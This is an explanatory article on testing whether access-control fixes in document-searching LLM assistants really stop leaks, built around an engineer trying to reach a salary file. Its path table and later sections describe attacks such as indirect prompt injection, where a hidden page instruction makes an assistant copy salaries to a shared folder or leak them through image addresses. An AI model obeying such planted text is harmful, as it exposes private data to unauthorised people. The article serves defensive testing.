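# Negative-access testing of security fixes in LLM applications

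## What a negative-access test is

A negative-access test is a security test that passes only if a specific user, service or program fails to obtain specific data or trigger a specific action. Security teams run these tests after a fix to find out whether someone who should not reach a resource still can. This is hard to determine in an LLM application because the same information can reach the same user by several routes. Such an application passes text to a large language model and uses the model's output, often with document search, tools and memory attached.

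Suppose a company's staff use an assistant that searches the company's documents and answers questions from the passages it finds. One document is a salary file, which Ana, who works in HR, may read, but Ben, an engineer, may not. Ben asked what the people on his team earn, and the assistant summarised the file for him. The developers then changed the document search so that it returns only documents the person asking has permission to open. When Ben asks the same question now, the assistant replies that it found no relevant documents.

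The developers want to be able to claim more than that. They want to say that after the fix, Ben cannot obtain the file's content by any path. Ben is the principal, meaning the user, service or agent on whose authority a request runs. The salary file is the protected resource. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) count derived drafts as protected resources, alongside source documents, credentials and operations on outside services, so a summary of the file needs protection as much as the file does. A path is any route by which the resource, or information about it, could reach a principal who has no right to it, including a truthful answer to whether Ben's colleague earns more than he does.

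Zhou and Zhang write the general requirement as a relation between two sets:

$$\alpha(\mathcal{E}(M(P))) \subseteq \llbracket P \rrbracket$$

Here $P$ is the approved policy, and $M(P)$ is the credentials and rules that implement it. $\mathcal{E}$ gives the effects that those controls allow, $\alpha$ restates the effects in the policy's own terms, and $\llbracket P \rrbracket$ is the set of effects that the policy permits. For example, the right-hand set contains "Ana reads the salary file" but not "Ben reads the salary file". The left-hand set contains everything the controls allow, whether or not anyone has seen it happen. A negative-access test searches for an effect in the left-hand set that is missing from the right-hand set, and finding even one refutes the claim.

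### How a request passes through the application

When Ben logs in, the application starts a session and establishes who he is. Later checks determine whether he may do a particular thing, and they all depend on his identity being passed along with the request. An application can lose that identity early. If the assistant connects to the document store under its own account, the store checks the assistant's permissions instead of Ben's and lets it read the salary file.

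Ben then types the prompt, and the application adds the developers' standing instructions to it. Code can inspect the prompt at this point, but the wording alone does not show whether the request is allowed. For example, Ana may ask "What does my team earn?", but Ben may not.

In the retrieval step, the application searches a document store and puts the passages it finds into the model's input. The search usually runs over an index, which developers build in advance by splitting documents into passages and copying them, so the index may well hold a second copy of the salary file. A check at this step has to compare the original file's permissions with the identity of the person asking. The developers in the example put their filter here. Cyber Security News reports similar advice, "authorize before retrieval", from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security.

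The retrieved passages join the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response, including instructions, the conversation and tool results. Code can still remove a passage at this stage. Removing its content is much harder after the model has processed it, because an ordinary model does not track which readers may see which sentence. Zhou and Zhang describe research systems, including CaMeL and Fides, in which code around the model keeps these access restrictions attached to the data.

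The model then produces text from the context. A model cannot contain a permission check in the strict sense. Developers can instruct or train it to decline, which changes how likely it is to disclose information.

Some of the model's output is tool calls, which name a function and its arguments, for instance to open a file by its number or send an email. Ordinary code carries out each call, so it can also refuse it. Zhou and Zhang distinguish the availability of a tool, which determines what an agent can invoke, from authorization, which determines what the agent may do. The tool's result goes back into the context, and the loop from context to model to tool may run many times before Ben sees an answer.

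Many assistants also have memory, notes that the application saves from one conversation and loads into later ones. A check can run when the application writes the notes and again when it loads them. The last place to check is the output, which includes the reply on Ben's screen and any email, shared page or log entry that the request produces. Code can check who the recipient is and scan the text for known strings.

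Each of these crossings needs its own decision. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an assistant that prepares a report from approved records. It needs one permission to read the records, another to send them to an outside service for processing, and another to hand the draft to a second agent for review. Delivery to the recipient has its own conditions. None of these permissions implies the next, so a correct decision about the salary file in the document search does not show that the file tool's decision is also correct.

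### Re-running the exploit, testing the claim, and red-teaming

The obvious first check after the fix is to type Ben's original question again, which repeats the reported exploit exactly. In the testing pages of its SAMM programme for software security, OWASP recommends an automated regression test for every fixed bug, so that a later release does not bring it back. Such a test takes little effort and is worth keeping. OWASP also recommends test cases for positive and negative access-control requirements. "Engineers cannot read the salary file" is a negative requirement, and it covers far more requests than Ben's original question.

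Suppose the original question now fails as it should. A tester logged in as Ben then asks the assistant to open the salary file by its file number. The request skips the document search, and the file tool returns the figures because it runs under the assistant's own account. Or the tester asks what the assistant told Ben last week about his team's pay, and the application loads the old summary from memory. In both cases, Ben gets the salaries even though the new filter works as intended. Zhou and Zhang describe the memory problem more generally, noting that withdrawing access to a source can block future reads, but information the workflow has already stored needs its own controls.

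A leftover copy is a more awkward case. Suppose someone in HR once pasted the salary table into a planning document that all engineers may open. The filter then returns the planning document to Ben, which is correct under the filter's rule. The test still fails because the claim was about the file's content, but the natural fix is to change the document's permissions rather than the assistant's code.

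Re-running the exploit therefore tests one path to a resource, while a negative-access test tries every path to it that the testers can identify. Red-teaming is broader still, because a red team plays the attacker and looks for any harm the application can do. The team might get the assistant to send spam or delete a calendar, which are important findings but have no bearing on Ben. It might also work for two weeks without touching the memory store, in which case the lack of findings about the salary file would be weak evidence that the file is protected.

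Older security practice has the same contrast. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for companies that handle payment cards, describes a penetration test as a simulated attack to find how far an attacker can get. The Council advises the parties to agree beforehand on the point at which the test is complete. Without such a limit, the work has no natural end, because an attacker has an "infinite number of ways" to make an application break, according to OWASP's *Testing Guide V4*. A negative-access test holds the principal and the resource fixed and varies only the path. This makes the job smaller, though testers can still miss some paths.

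### Enforced and behavioural fixes

The developers could instead have responded to Ben's report by adding a line to the assistant's instructions telling it never to discuss salaries with anyone outside HR. That would be a behavioural fix, which relies on the model declining. Further training is also a behavioural fix, as is adding a filter model, a second model that reads each reply and judges whether to let it through. The permission filter on the search is an enforced fix, because code blocks the access whatever the model outputs. "Behavioural fix" and "enforced fix" are working labels and do not come from a standard.

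Under the behavioural fix, the salary file still enters the context whenever Ben asks about pay. Whether he receives it depends on what the model writes, which varies with his wording and, in most applications, from one run to the next, because the software picks each piece of text partly at random. Under the enforced fix, the file's passages never enter the context through the search, so the model has nothing from that search to give Ben, even if it tries to help him.

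The kind of fix determines how to test it. For the search filter, a tester can call the search directly with Ben's identity, without the model, and check what it returns. The tester can also replace the model with a script that issues every tool call capable of fetching the file. Most of the effort then goes into finding routes that the check does not cover. Testing a behavioural fix requires the real model, many repetitions and many wordings, and the result is a frequency. Zhou and Zhang argue that an evaluation should cover both an agent's observed behaviour and the unauthorised effects that remain possible. A hundred refusals to Ben cover the agent's observed behaviour but do not show whether he could still get the file.

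Web developers learned a version of this lesson earlier. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* says that a check running in the user's browser must never decide whether to grant access, because the user can easily bypass it. A model's refusal has a similar weakness, because the person it should stop can influence the result. Ben has less control over the model, though, since he can rewrite code in his browser at will but can influence the model only through the text he supplies.

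A filter model is a behavioural fix because its verdict comes from a model. It may look like an enforced fix, since ordinary code blocks the reply when the verdict is "no". Zhou and Zhang make a related point about a workflow that lets a source answer only "yes" or "no" on whether a draft has approval for release. They say the format limits the source's answer but doesn't give it authority to approve anything.

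Enforcement does not guarantee correctness either. In another of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an assistant to send one summary to one recipient. The policy records this accurately, but the system then issues a credential that allows the assistant to send any mail. The mail service validates the credential correctly and would deliver to anyone. The search filter could fail in the same way if the index recorded the salary file as open to all staff.

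### Ancestry in web and payment-card security

The core of the method comes from authorization testing of websites. OWASP's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema (OTG-AUTHZ-002)* gives an example close to that of Ana and Ben. A shared directory holds a PDF that only user test1 should be able to read, and the tester checks whether user test2 can get it. To test an administrator's function that creates accounts, the tester sends the request as an ordinary user and judges the result by whether the new account exists and works. A newer version, in Y-Security's *Testing for Bypassing Authorization Schema* (2026), covers access without logging in, "horizontal" access to another user's resources, and "vertical" access to the powers of a higher role. Ben's case is closest to horizontal access. The cheat sheet uses payroll as its example of this, where an accountant and a sales representative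 may hold the same rank, but the sales representative should not see payroll data.

Programmers have long written such tests routinely. Dong's *Test for unauthorized access* describes a task whose whole specification is "Check if user A can access user B's resource". *Source code for object_storage.test_account_services_negative*, from the test suite of the open-source cloud platform OpenStack, includes a test tagged "negative" that tries to list stored containers as a user without authorization. The cheat sheet also warns that results can be misread. If a user changes the account number in a web address from 901 to 523 and nothing comes back, the application may have refused the request, or account 523 may not exist. Testers therefore also run a case in which access should succeed.

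The closest precedent for the phrase "by any path" comes from payment-card security. Companies that handle card data often use segmentation, which separates the systems that hold the data from the rest of the network. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Guidance for PCI DSS Scoping and Network Segmentation* (2017) counts a system as outside the protected zone only if it cannot reach that zone "either via the in-scope system or via any other method". The Council pays particular attention to shared services, such as login directories and backup tools, which connect to both sides. Office computers may use the directory, but testers must verify that nobody can reach the card data through it. The salary assistant is a shared service in this sense, since it serves engineers and has access to HR's files.

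Under the PCI Security Standards Council's penetration-testing guidance, the tester should actively look for routes into the protected zone and test every segmentation method in use. If a network is too large to test from every segment, the tester may examine each type of control instead. The tester should also use accounts that have no right to access card data, and repeat the tests after any correction. Service providers must test their segmentation at least every six months and after any change to it, according to the Council's *How often must service providers test penetration testing segmentation controls* (2025).

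These older tests mostly check whether a record or a connection comes through. An LLM application can also paraphrase the record, round its figures or answer a question about it, which makes a leak harder to recognise. Guidance for such applications covers the risk of leaks. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 list ranks disclosure of sensitive information second, after prompt injection, and has separate entries for exposure of hidden context and for weaknesses in the indexes behind document search. RAND's *Access Controls*, part of a guide to securing AI systems, repeats OWASP's advice to write unit and integration tests for authorization logic.

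"Negative-access testing" is a descriptive name, not the title of an established standard. It is narrower than the "negative testing" in OWASP's *Requirements-driven Testing*, which means trying every kind of misuse and abuse to expose unexpected flaws. Formal requirements appear under authorization testing and segmentation testing.

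## What a passed test can prove in principle

Suppose a tester logs in as Ben, tries five hundred prompts and never sees a salary. The developers claim that Ben cannot obtain the file's content. That claim covers every prompt he could type, in every order, with any contents in the assistant's memory and index. Five hundred failed attempts leave nearly all of those cases untested. If prompt 501 brings up the salary table, the claim is false despite the earlier failures.

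*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a safety property as a rule that forbids a "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and no later event can undo. Access control is a safety property. A finite log showing that the search returned the salary file to Ben permanently refutes the claim that the search never gives him that file. A log without such an event shows only that he did not receive the file from the search during the recorded run.

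Untested inputs are a bigger problem in LLM applications than in ordinary software. Someone testing a payroll form can often sort the inputs into a few classes and try one from each, because the code treats every member of a class alike. Nobody knows how to sort prompts this way, because the model's answers vary with the wording and from run to run. Repeated trials can bound how often the tested prompts succeed, but that bound does not cover untested prompts.

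### Shrinking the claim

The result is much stronger if the model never receives the file. A model computes its response from its trained weights and its context. If neither depends on the salary file, the response cannot depend on it either, however Ben words his question.

The argument has to cover a whole conversation, including tool calls. Let $f$ be the content of the salary file, $s$ everything else the application stores, and $x$ what Ben types. Ordinary code $B$ builds the context $c_1$, the model $M$ produces a response $r_1$ at random with probabilities that depend on the context, and ordinary code $T$ carries out any tool calls in the response:

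$$c_1 = B(x, s, f), \qquad r_1 \sim M(\cdot \mid c_1), \qquad c_2 = c_1 + r_1 + T(r_1, s, f)$$

Now suppose that, in a session running on Ben's authority, swapping the file's content for any other content $f'$ makes no difference to either piece of code:

$$B(x,s,f) = B(x,s,f') \ \text{ for every } x, \qquad T(r,s,f) = T(r,s,f') \ \text{ for every } r$$

Then $c_1$ is the same for both contents, so each possible $r_1$ has the same probability under both. For any given $r_1$ the tool results are the same, so $c_2$ is also the same, and the same reasoning applies to every later turn. If a tool saves something, such as a memory note, the saved data must also be the same for both contents. This holds however the model behaves, even if it helps Ben try to steal the file.

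The conditions must still hold for every $x$, but $B$ and $T$ are ordinary code that a person can read. If the search first discards every document Ben may not open and only then uses his question, the question cannot retrieve the file, and a reviewer can confirm this for all prompts at once. *Authorization Before Retrieval* shows one way to build such a search. The application evaluates the access policy for the person asking, turns what remains of the policy into a database filter, and ranks passages by relevance only within the permitted set.

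Thornton, Pritom and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Conductor*, exhaustively tested a gate between an assistant and a store of clinical documents. The gate decides from six inputs: the requester's role, the context of that role, the people the requester is responsible for, and the document's permitted roles, sensitivity and subject. It doesn't use the request text, so no phrasing can widen access. With 24 requesters and 105 documents, there were only 2,520 decisions to check, and the gate got all of them right according to its policy. A model that decides by reading the request can't be tested exhaustively in this way.

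The argument fails once the file enters the context. Researchers can label data and track the labels through ordinary programs, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes precise tracking inside a model as an open problem. For now, one can only assume that the output carries the labels of everything in the context. If the context contains both the salary file and the canteen menu, even an answer about lunch must be treated as possibly derived from the salary file.

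### Where the assumptions can fail

The argument proves something about Ben only if the running application gives the search the user's identity and the labels the search reads are right. Thornton and colleagues asked language models to label their documents and found that some reproduced the list of permitted roles on as few as 23% of them. When they repeated the same request five times, between 13 and 124 access decisions changed, depending on the model configuration. If a company lets a model label its documents, the model's errors and inconsistency can therefore affect which documents the filter lets through.

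Every other route into the context needs the same check, including saved memory and any cache that could give Ben an answer the assistant prepared for Ana. Thornton and colleagues say their gate does not control the repetition of earlier context. Zhou and Zhang point out that a single agent action may trigger effects across tools, other agents and outside services, which makes it hard to check every protected operation.

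Restricted data can also leak through the model's weights. If the company trained its model on a folder of HR documents, the weights may contain the salary figures, and no filter on the search will remove them. Ruling this out requires knowing what the model was trained on, which the developers may be unable to verify for a model they bought.

A subtler failure occurs when code uses the file before checking permission. If the search ranks all documents and then removes the forbidden ones, the text of the salary file is gone, but Thornton and colleagues warn that the order of the remaining results can still carry information about the file. They therefore check permission before fetching any content.

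Even careful enforcement code can have gaps. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two in CaMeL, a research system that keeps access restrictions attached to data. In the first, a program sets a flag to "rich" and clears it only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the clearing step never runs, so CaMeL never marks the flag as secret, even though it reveals that the balance is high. The second gap is in a retry loop that runs outside the part of the program CaMeL tracks. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on one bit of the secret, so an attacker can learn the whole secret through repeated attempts. In the salary assistant, a retry or an error message that depends on the file would invalidate the argument in the same way.

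### Non-interference

The condition that the file "makes no difference" to what Ben sees has a standard name in computer security, non-interference. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, defined it for a system that takes commands from users and shows each user some output. Write $w$ for a sequence of commands, each with the user who issued it, and $[\![w]\!]_u$ for what user $u$ sees after the sequence has run. For a set of commands $A$, let $P_A(w)$ be the same sequence with every command in $A$ deleted. The commands in $A$ do not interfere with $u$ if

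$$[\![w]\!]_u = [\![P_A(w)]\!]_u \quad \text{for every sequence } w$$

Let $A$ be the set of commands that create, edit or delete the salary file. In one sequence, Ana creates the file and edits it to raise someone's pay, then Ben asks the assistant about his team. Removing the commands in $A$ leaves only Ben's question. Non-interference requires the assistant to show Ben the same thing with or without those commands, and likewise for every other sequence.

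This is stricter than denying Ben the file. If he asks to open it and the assistant replies "permission denied", he hasn't read anything, but without Ana's commands he would have seen "no such file". Goguen and Meseguer give the same example. If a file did not exist at the start, and commands on it do not interfere with a user, the system will always report to that user that the file doesn't exist. Their definition covers only what the system outputs, not what Ana tells Ben directly.

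Non-interference also needs a different kind of evidence from access control. Suppose the assistant tells Ben that his team lead probably earns £85,000, which matches the figure in the file. The tester can't tell from the answer alone whether the model read the file or guessed well from published pay surveys. If the tester changes the figure in the file to £97,000, asks again, and gets £97,000, guessing becomes a poor explanation.

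Clarkson and Schneider distinguish properties of individual runs from properties of whole sets of runs, which they call hyperproperties. Access control is a property of individual runs, since each run either contains a forbidden operation or does not. Non-interference is a hyperproperty, because whether one run is acceptable depends on what happens in another. Two finite runs are enough to refute some hyperproperties. Researchers check these by self-composition, in which they run a program and a copy with renamed variables on the same public inputs but different secrets, then check that the public outputs match.

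### The paired test

Testers can do the same with the salary assistant. They build two copies of the application that differ only in the content of the salary file, with the same index settings, memory, model version and clock. They then run Ben's queries against both and compare the responses. If everything else is the same, any difference must come from the file. Ana's queries should produce different answers on the two copies. Otherwise, the test could not have detected a leak.

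Changing one salary in the second file while keeping the file's name and length tests whether the figures leak. Removing the file from one copy instead tests whether Ben can detect that it exists, which is closer to Goguen and Meseguer's definition. A developer who wants to hide only the figures might accept an application that passes the first comparison and fails the second.

Random sampling complicates all of this. Two copies with the same file will often word their answers differently, so a difference in wording no longer shows a leak. What has to match is the probability of each possible answer. Garby and colleagues define non-interference for programs that call a model in terms of these distributions, and show that their definition reduces to the ordinary one if the model is deterministic. The gap between two distributions $\mu$ and $\nu$ has a simple measure, the statistical distance:

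$$\Delta(\mu,\nu) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_q |\mu(q) - \nu(q)|$$

Suppose Ben asks whether his team lead earns more than he does, and the assistant answers "yes" in 60% of runs with one file and 50% with the other, and "no" otherwise. The distance between the two answer distributions is 0.1. For this one question, a tester would need nearly 400 runs with each file to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

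A system can leak a secret even when both copies have the same possible answers. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so comparing them doesn't reveal the leak. But if the system picks among its three options with equal probability, the output matches the secret two times out of three.

For these reasons, comparing contexts gives a clearer result than comparing answers. The code that builds the context is usually deterministic, or testers can make it so by fixing the clock, request numbers and any randomness in the search. The two contexts should then match character for character. A single mismatch refutes the exclusion argument, which claims that the model never had the passage. It doesn't show that Ben obtained anything, because the model might not have used the passage.

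On later turns, the two copies may make different tool calls because they receive different random responses from the model. To prevent this, the tester can replace the model in both copies with the same recorded responses. Garby and colleagues make a similar separation in their formal work, where an otherwise deterministic interpreter takes the model's responses as outside input. With the responses fixed, any difference in the tool results comes from the code or the data it reads.

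An answer can also conceal a retrieval failure. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) reports experiments with AnythingLLM, an application for asking questions about stored documents. When the researchers entered random strings, the model generally refused to answer, but the search still returned document passages that the attacker could see. A tester reading only the model's reply would have recorded a refusal. The comparison should therefore include both the context and everything the application sends to Ben, such as source lists and error messages. Comparing contexts also cannot detect salary figures in the weights, since both copies use the same model.

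A clean paired test covers only the queries and file versions it used. It is most useful alongside the code review, which gives a reason to expect the same result for other prompts. The test can then reveal something the review missed, such as a cache that nobody knew about.

### Can a program check every case?

A program that could determine from any system's access rules whether Ben could ever gain access would be better still. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no such program can exist for their general model.

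The model is a table with a row for each user or process and a column for each object. Each cell lists the rights that the user or process has over the object. A fixed list of commands changes the table. Each command may first check that certain rights are present, and then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. A right "leaks" if a command enters it in a cell that didn't have it before. The question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can leak a given right.

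Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman showed that whether a right can leak is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer correctly for every system and starting table. They proved this by using access rules to build a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Users represent the cells of the machine's tape, rights represent the symbols on it, and a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. Since no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, none can decide whether the right will leak. They also showed that, for one particular set of commands, no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every starting table.

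The question is decidable if every command performs only one basic operation. It is also decidable if commands cannot create new users or objects, but that version is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for such problems. According to O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results*, from a computer-security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system that same year for which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size.

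It may still be possible to verify the salary assistant. Harrison and colleagues say that their result does not rule out deciding safety for a particular situation in a particular system. They also advise removing trusted users from the table before asking the safety question, because otherwise the answer is trivially that Ana could give Ben access. If only HR staff can change document permissions, then once they are removed, no remaining command can give Ben the right to read the file, and the answer is immediate. The problem becomes harder if the developers add a tool that lets engineers create shared workspaces and pass rights to one another, because the analysis must then consider chains of commands.

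The theorem does rule out a universal scanner that certifies any set of access rules. Even in the decidable case with one operation per command, proving a leak and proving safety are asymmetric, as they are in testing. A leak has a short proof, the list of commands that produces it, but Harrison and colleagues think that probably no method can guarantee a short proof of safety. Their model also tracks rights rather than text, so it would miss the copy of the salaries in the planning document.

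### Access and inference

Ben can learn about the salary file without reading any of it. He might learn that it exists, because the assistant says "permission denied" or reports a result count that includes a hidden document. He might learn its topic from a file name such as "Redundancy payments, autumn". Or he might work out a salary from documents he is allowed to read. Suppose his team consists of Ben, a junior engineer and the team lead. A budget open to all engineers lists their combined pay as £210,000, and a job advert lists the junior engineer's pay as £55,000. Ben earns £70,000, so the team lead earns £85,000. The assistant can find both documents and do the subtraction for him.

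The developers built their search filter to keep the file's text out of Ben's results. It did not defend against that subtraction, since he could open every document involved. Whether it hides the file's existence depends on implementation details, such as whether the search counts results before or after filtering. *Permit* (2026) notes that document filters reduce direct leakage, but that a model can still disclose information indirectly by recombining or inferring it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates who can access retrieved knowledge from what people can infer from it, and lists defences made specifically to suppress signs that a document is in the collection.

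Non-interference covers only some of these leaks. It forbids the "permission denied" message, because that reply depends on the file's existence. But Goguen and Meseguer state that their approach does not address what they call the aggregation problem, where someone infers unauthorised information from authorised information. In the budget example, changing only the salary file leaves Ben's answer at £85,000, so the paired test passes even though he has the correct figure.

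If the finance system instead calculated the budget from the salary file, and the testers rebuilt the budget for each copy, Ben's answer would change with the file and the test would report a difference. The code would still follow the permissions exactly, because someone had decided that engineers may see the total. The company would have to decide whether publishing that total for a team of three is acceptable, since changing the search filter would not settle that.

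## How to design the test

Before testing, the developers have to decide exactly what they are claiming. For instance, they need to decide whether it counts as a leak if Ben works out a salary from the open budget. If they wait until a tester reports such a case, they will be tempted to choose the answer that makes the test pass.

### Writing the claim

"The salary file is secure" is too vague to test. A testable claim names a principal, a resource, an operation and the state of the system. For the salary assistant, it might read:

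> Ben, using an ordinary engineer's login, cannot read, search, summarise, export or receive any figure from the salary file. This holds in the new build with every connector on and the old build's memory and caches still in place. Figures he calculates from documents he is allowed to read do not count.

The claim lists several operations because different code may carry out each one. The assistant might read a file with Ben's permissions but export it through an overnight job that runs under the assistant's own account.

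Testers can easily overlook the state of the system. If they install the new build on a clean machine, the summary the assistant saved for Ben last week won't be there to leak. To test the system that staff will use, testers should run the original exploit on a copy of the old build and then upgrade that copy in place.

### Listing the paths

The next step is to list every way in which the figures could reach Ben, with at least one attempt for each.

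| Path | Attempt |
|---|---|
| Direct prompt | Ben asks about his team's pay in several wordings, without naming the file |
| Injected content | Ben hides instructions in a page that Ana's assistant will read |
| Search indexes | Ben asks questions that only the salary file answers, once for each index |
| Tools | Ben asks the assistant to open, export or email the file by its number |
| Memory | Ben asks what the assistant told him about pay before the fix |
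| Caches | Ana asks a question, then Ben asks it in the same words |
| Citations and previews | Ben reads the source list, file titles and preview text beside each answer |
| Logs | Ben opens the developers' logging dashboard and looks for Ana's session |
| Other agents | Ben asks the assistant to hand the job to a reporting agent |
| Interfaces beneath the assistant | Ben calls the search service and the database directly |

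The injected-content attempt runs under Ana's login because a tester who logs in only as Ben would miss the problem. Suppose Ben writes a project page with a hidden instruction to copy pay data into a shared folder. When Ana asks about the project, her assistant reads the page, opens the salary file and copies the figures to the folder, where Ben can read them. This happens even though the filter works correctly, since Ana is allowed to read the salary file. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

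The order of the questions matters when testing a cache. An application may save an answer to reuse when the same question comes up again. AppSec Labs, a security firm that publishes a catalogue of test cases for LLM applications, warns that a cache keyed on the question alone will give one user's answer to another. Ana must therefore ask first, because if Ben does, her answer isn't in the cache yet and the test passes whether or not the flaw exists.

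Logs deserve attention because Ben, as an engineer, may have access to the dashboard where developers trace requests, and it may hold the full text of Ana's conversations. *Information Leaked to Vector Store*, from FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, lists prompt logs, caches and embeddings as places where an application can leak data. Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent passages in a search index. People cannot read them directly, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct the text from them.

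The assistant may query the database under its own account instead of Ben's, which ISC2's *Secure RAG Pipeline as a Data Access Layer* (2026) calls the deepest design flaw. The tester should therefore call the search service directly with Ben's login, with no login, and with Ben's login but Ana's user number in the request. The last call shows whether the service checks who is calling or accepts any user number it receives. AWS's *Document-level access controls* warns that customers must not rely on the AWS document filter alone without authentication upstream.

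An index may also offer several kinds of search. The FINOS vector-store control CCC.Vector.CN03 calls for document-level access control on every query path, including similarity search, searches that combine methods, and searches filtered by metadata such as author or department. An earlier version, *Enforce Metadata-Level Access Controls*, required the service to check that the requester may use the field they are filtering on. Without this check, Ben might filter for HR documents with a pay band above £100,000 and learn something from the number of results.

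To build the list, testers can start from the file and write down each process that reads it, each place where that process saves something, and everyone who can read what is saved there. They continue until they reach something Ben can see. They can then check the list against the document store's access log, which shows which accounts opened the file last month. An account that nobody recognises probably belongs to a path missing from the list. These steps won't find copies that staff made by hand, so the testers should also search the company's documents for a few distinctive lines from the file.

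### Planting canaries

If Ben does see a salary, the testers need to know which copy of the file it came from. They can find out by planting a different canary in each copy. A canary is a made-up string that should appear nowhere else.

A random code such as "QX7-MARLIN" is easy to search for, but a model summarising pay will probably leave it out. An invented employee with an odd salary works better because the summary is likely to include that salary. For example, the testers might add Maren Oduvale, a facilities coordinator, to a test copy of the salary file. The salary figures should differ enough that the testers can still tell them apart after rounding.

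The index normally copies whatever is in the file, so the testers have to change the salary between copies:

1. In the old build, they set Maren's salary to £214,300 and ask Ben's original question. The assistant saves that figure in his memory.
2. They upgrade to the new build, change the salary to £187,600 and rebuild the index. Ana then asks about Maren's pay, which puts £187,600 in the cache.
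3. They change the salary to £163,900 and rebuild the index again.
4. They pause indexing and change the salary in the file itself to £241,200.

They also post a message in HR's private chat giving Maren's salary as £132,500. If Ben now learns that she earns "about £190,000", the figure came from the cache. If he learns that she earns £241,200, something opened the file directly. Some applications clear their cache after an index rebuild, so their cache test has to come before step 3.

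Ben's prompts must never contain a canary, since the model might repeat it. Each run can also leave new copies of a canary in memory, caches and logs, so the testers should save a snapshot of the prepared system and restore it before every run. They should do all of this in a test environment with invented salaries and never edit the real payroll file for a test.

### Running the controls

If Ben receives nothing, the permission filter may have worked, or the test itself may be broken. Control runs help to tell these apart.

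In the basic positive control, Ana makes the same request through the same path and should receive the canary. If she doesn't, the index may be empty, the tool may have crashed, or the model may be refusing everyone. Any of these would also have produced a clean result for Ben.

Ana's run can't reveal a problem with Ben's account. If his login has expired, Ana still gets her answer, but every request from Ben fails whether or not the fix works. Ben therefore needs his own positive control, such as asking for the engineering handbook through the same path.

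The testers then run Ben's attempt on the old build, where he should obtain the canary. If he doesn't, they have not reproduced the reported problem. They may have used the wrong file number, or the search may rank Maren's row too low to return it. In either case, a clean result on the new build would not be evidence that the fix works.

Even if the old build leaks and the new one doesn't, the filter may not be the reason. The same release might include a new model that avoids all questions about pay. To check, the testers remove only the filter from the new build and repeat Ben's attempt. If the filter was blocking the leak, the canary should reappear. This is a form of mutation testing, in which programmers deliberately put a fault into software to see whether their tests detect it. The check also helps when the old build can no longer run, for example because a provider has withdrawn the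 model it used.

Smaller faults are more informative than removing the whole filter. The testers might make the filter use the assistant's identity instead of Ben's, or treat a document with no permission label as open to everyone. If the tests still pass with the second fault in place, they probably include no unlabelled document, and the testers should add one. The testers should also use a separate fault for each path, because removing the search filter doesn't show whether the tests cover a check inside the file tool.

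### Deciding whether a leak occurred

The oracle is the rule or instrument used to decide whether a leak occurred. The simplest is a person reading the assistant's reply, but this misses many leaks.

Even if the assistant tells Ben, "I'm sorry, I can't share salary information", the search may have put the salary file into the context. AppSec Labs considers a system to have no access control if it retrieves widely and relies on the model to withhold information. The signs of failure in its catalogue include a model declining but naming the source, or refusing to repeat something it demonstrably received.

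The testers should therefore look in four places. The retrieval trace lists the passages that the search put into the context. The tool log records each call, its arguments, the account it ran under and the result. Outbound traffic shows what the application sent to other servers, and the final answer shows what Ben saw.

Outbound traffic matters most when testing injected content. Hidden instructions might tell the model to put Maren's salary into the web address of an image. Ana would see a broken picture while her browser sent the salary to a server that Ben controls. Testers can catch this by running their own server and putting its address in the hidden instructions. AppSec Labs uses a similar server to check whether the software that processes uploaded documents contacts outside servers.

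These instruments need checking too. During Ana's run, the canary should appear in both the retrieval trace and her answer. If it appears only in her answer, the trace is missing a path, and an empty trace for Ben is weak evidence that the canary wasn't retrieved for him.

A canary in the trace means the search filter has failed, even if the model never mentions the canary. With a behavioural fix, the canary is expected to appear in the trace, so the testers have to judge the fix by the answer and the outbound traffic.

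#### Disguised and partial leaks

Searching the answer for "£241,200" will miss "roughly 240k", "two hundred and forty-one thousand" and "just under a quarter of a million". A better search extracts every number, converts it to a standard form and allows some rounding. This also creates false alarms. The testers can measure these by asking the same questions on a copy of the system without canaries, where any match is a coincidence.

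Translation changes most words but usually leaves numbers intact, which is another reason to use a salary as the canary. Names may change when the answer uses another alphabet, so testers can translate the answer back into English before searching. To catch encoded leaks, they can prepare encoded forms of the canary in advance. Base64, a common way of writing data as plain characters, encodes three bytes at a time, so the same salary can appear in three forms depending on its position in the text. A canary may be split across several replies, so testers should search the whole conversation as well as each message.

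Partial leaks are harder to find. Ben could ask whether Maren earns more than £128,000, then use each answer to choose a threshold that halves the remaining range. If her salary is between zero and £256,000, eight truthful answers narrow it to a range of £1,000, because $256{,}000/2^8 = 1{,}000$. The answers contain only "yes" or "no", so searching them for the canary will miss the leak.

Testers can instead set the salaries at random, ask 20 yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are equally likely to be yes or no, and count how many the assistant gets right. An assistant that was guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. A score that high suggests a leak, and the paired test, which changes the salary and asks again, can confirm it.

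#### Using a model as the judge

When there are thousands of replies to check, testers often give a second model the secret and each reply, and ask it whether the reply reveals the secret. This judge model can recognise paraphrases that a string search would miss, but it also makes mistakes.

Jannawar's master's thesis, *AI Security Compliance and Testing Framework for Large Language Model Systems* (2026), compared a model judge with two working security professionals on 91 records from attacks on test applications. The judge and the professionals agreed on 86 of the records (94.5%). None of the five disagreements was between "success" and "no success", the labels for whether an attack had worked.

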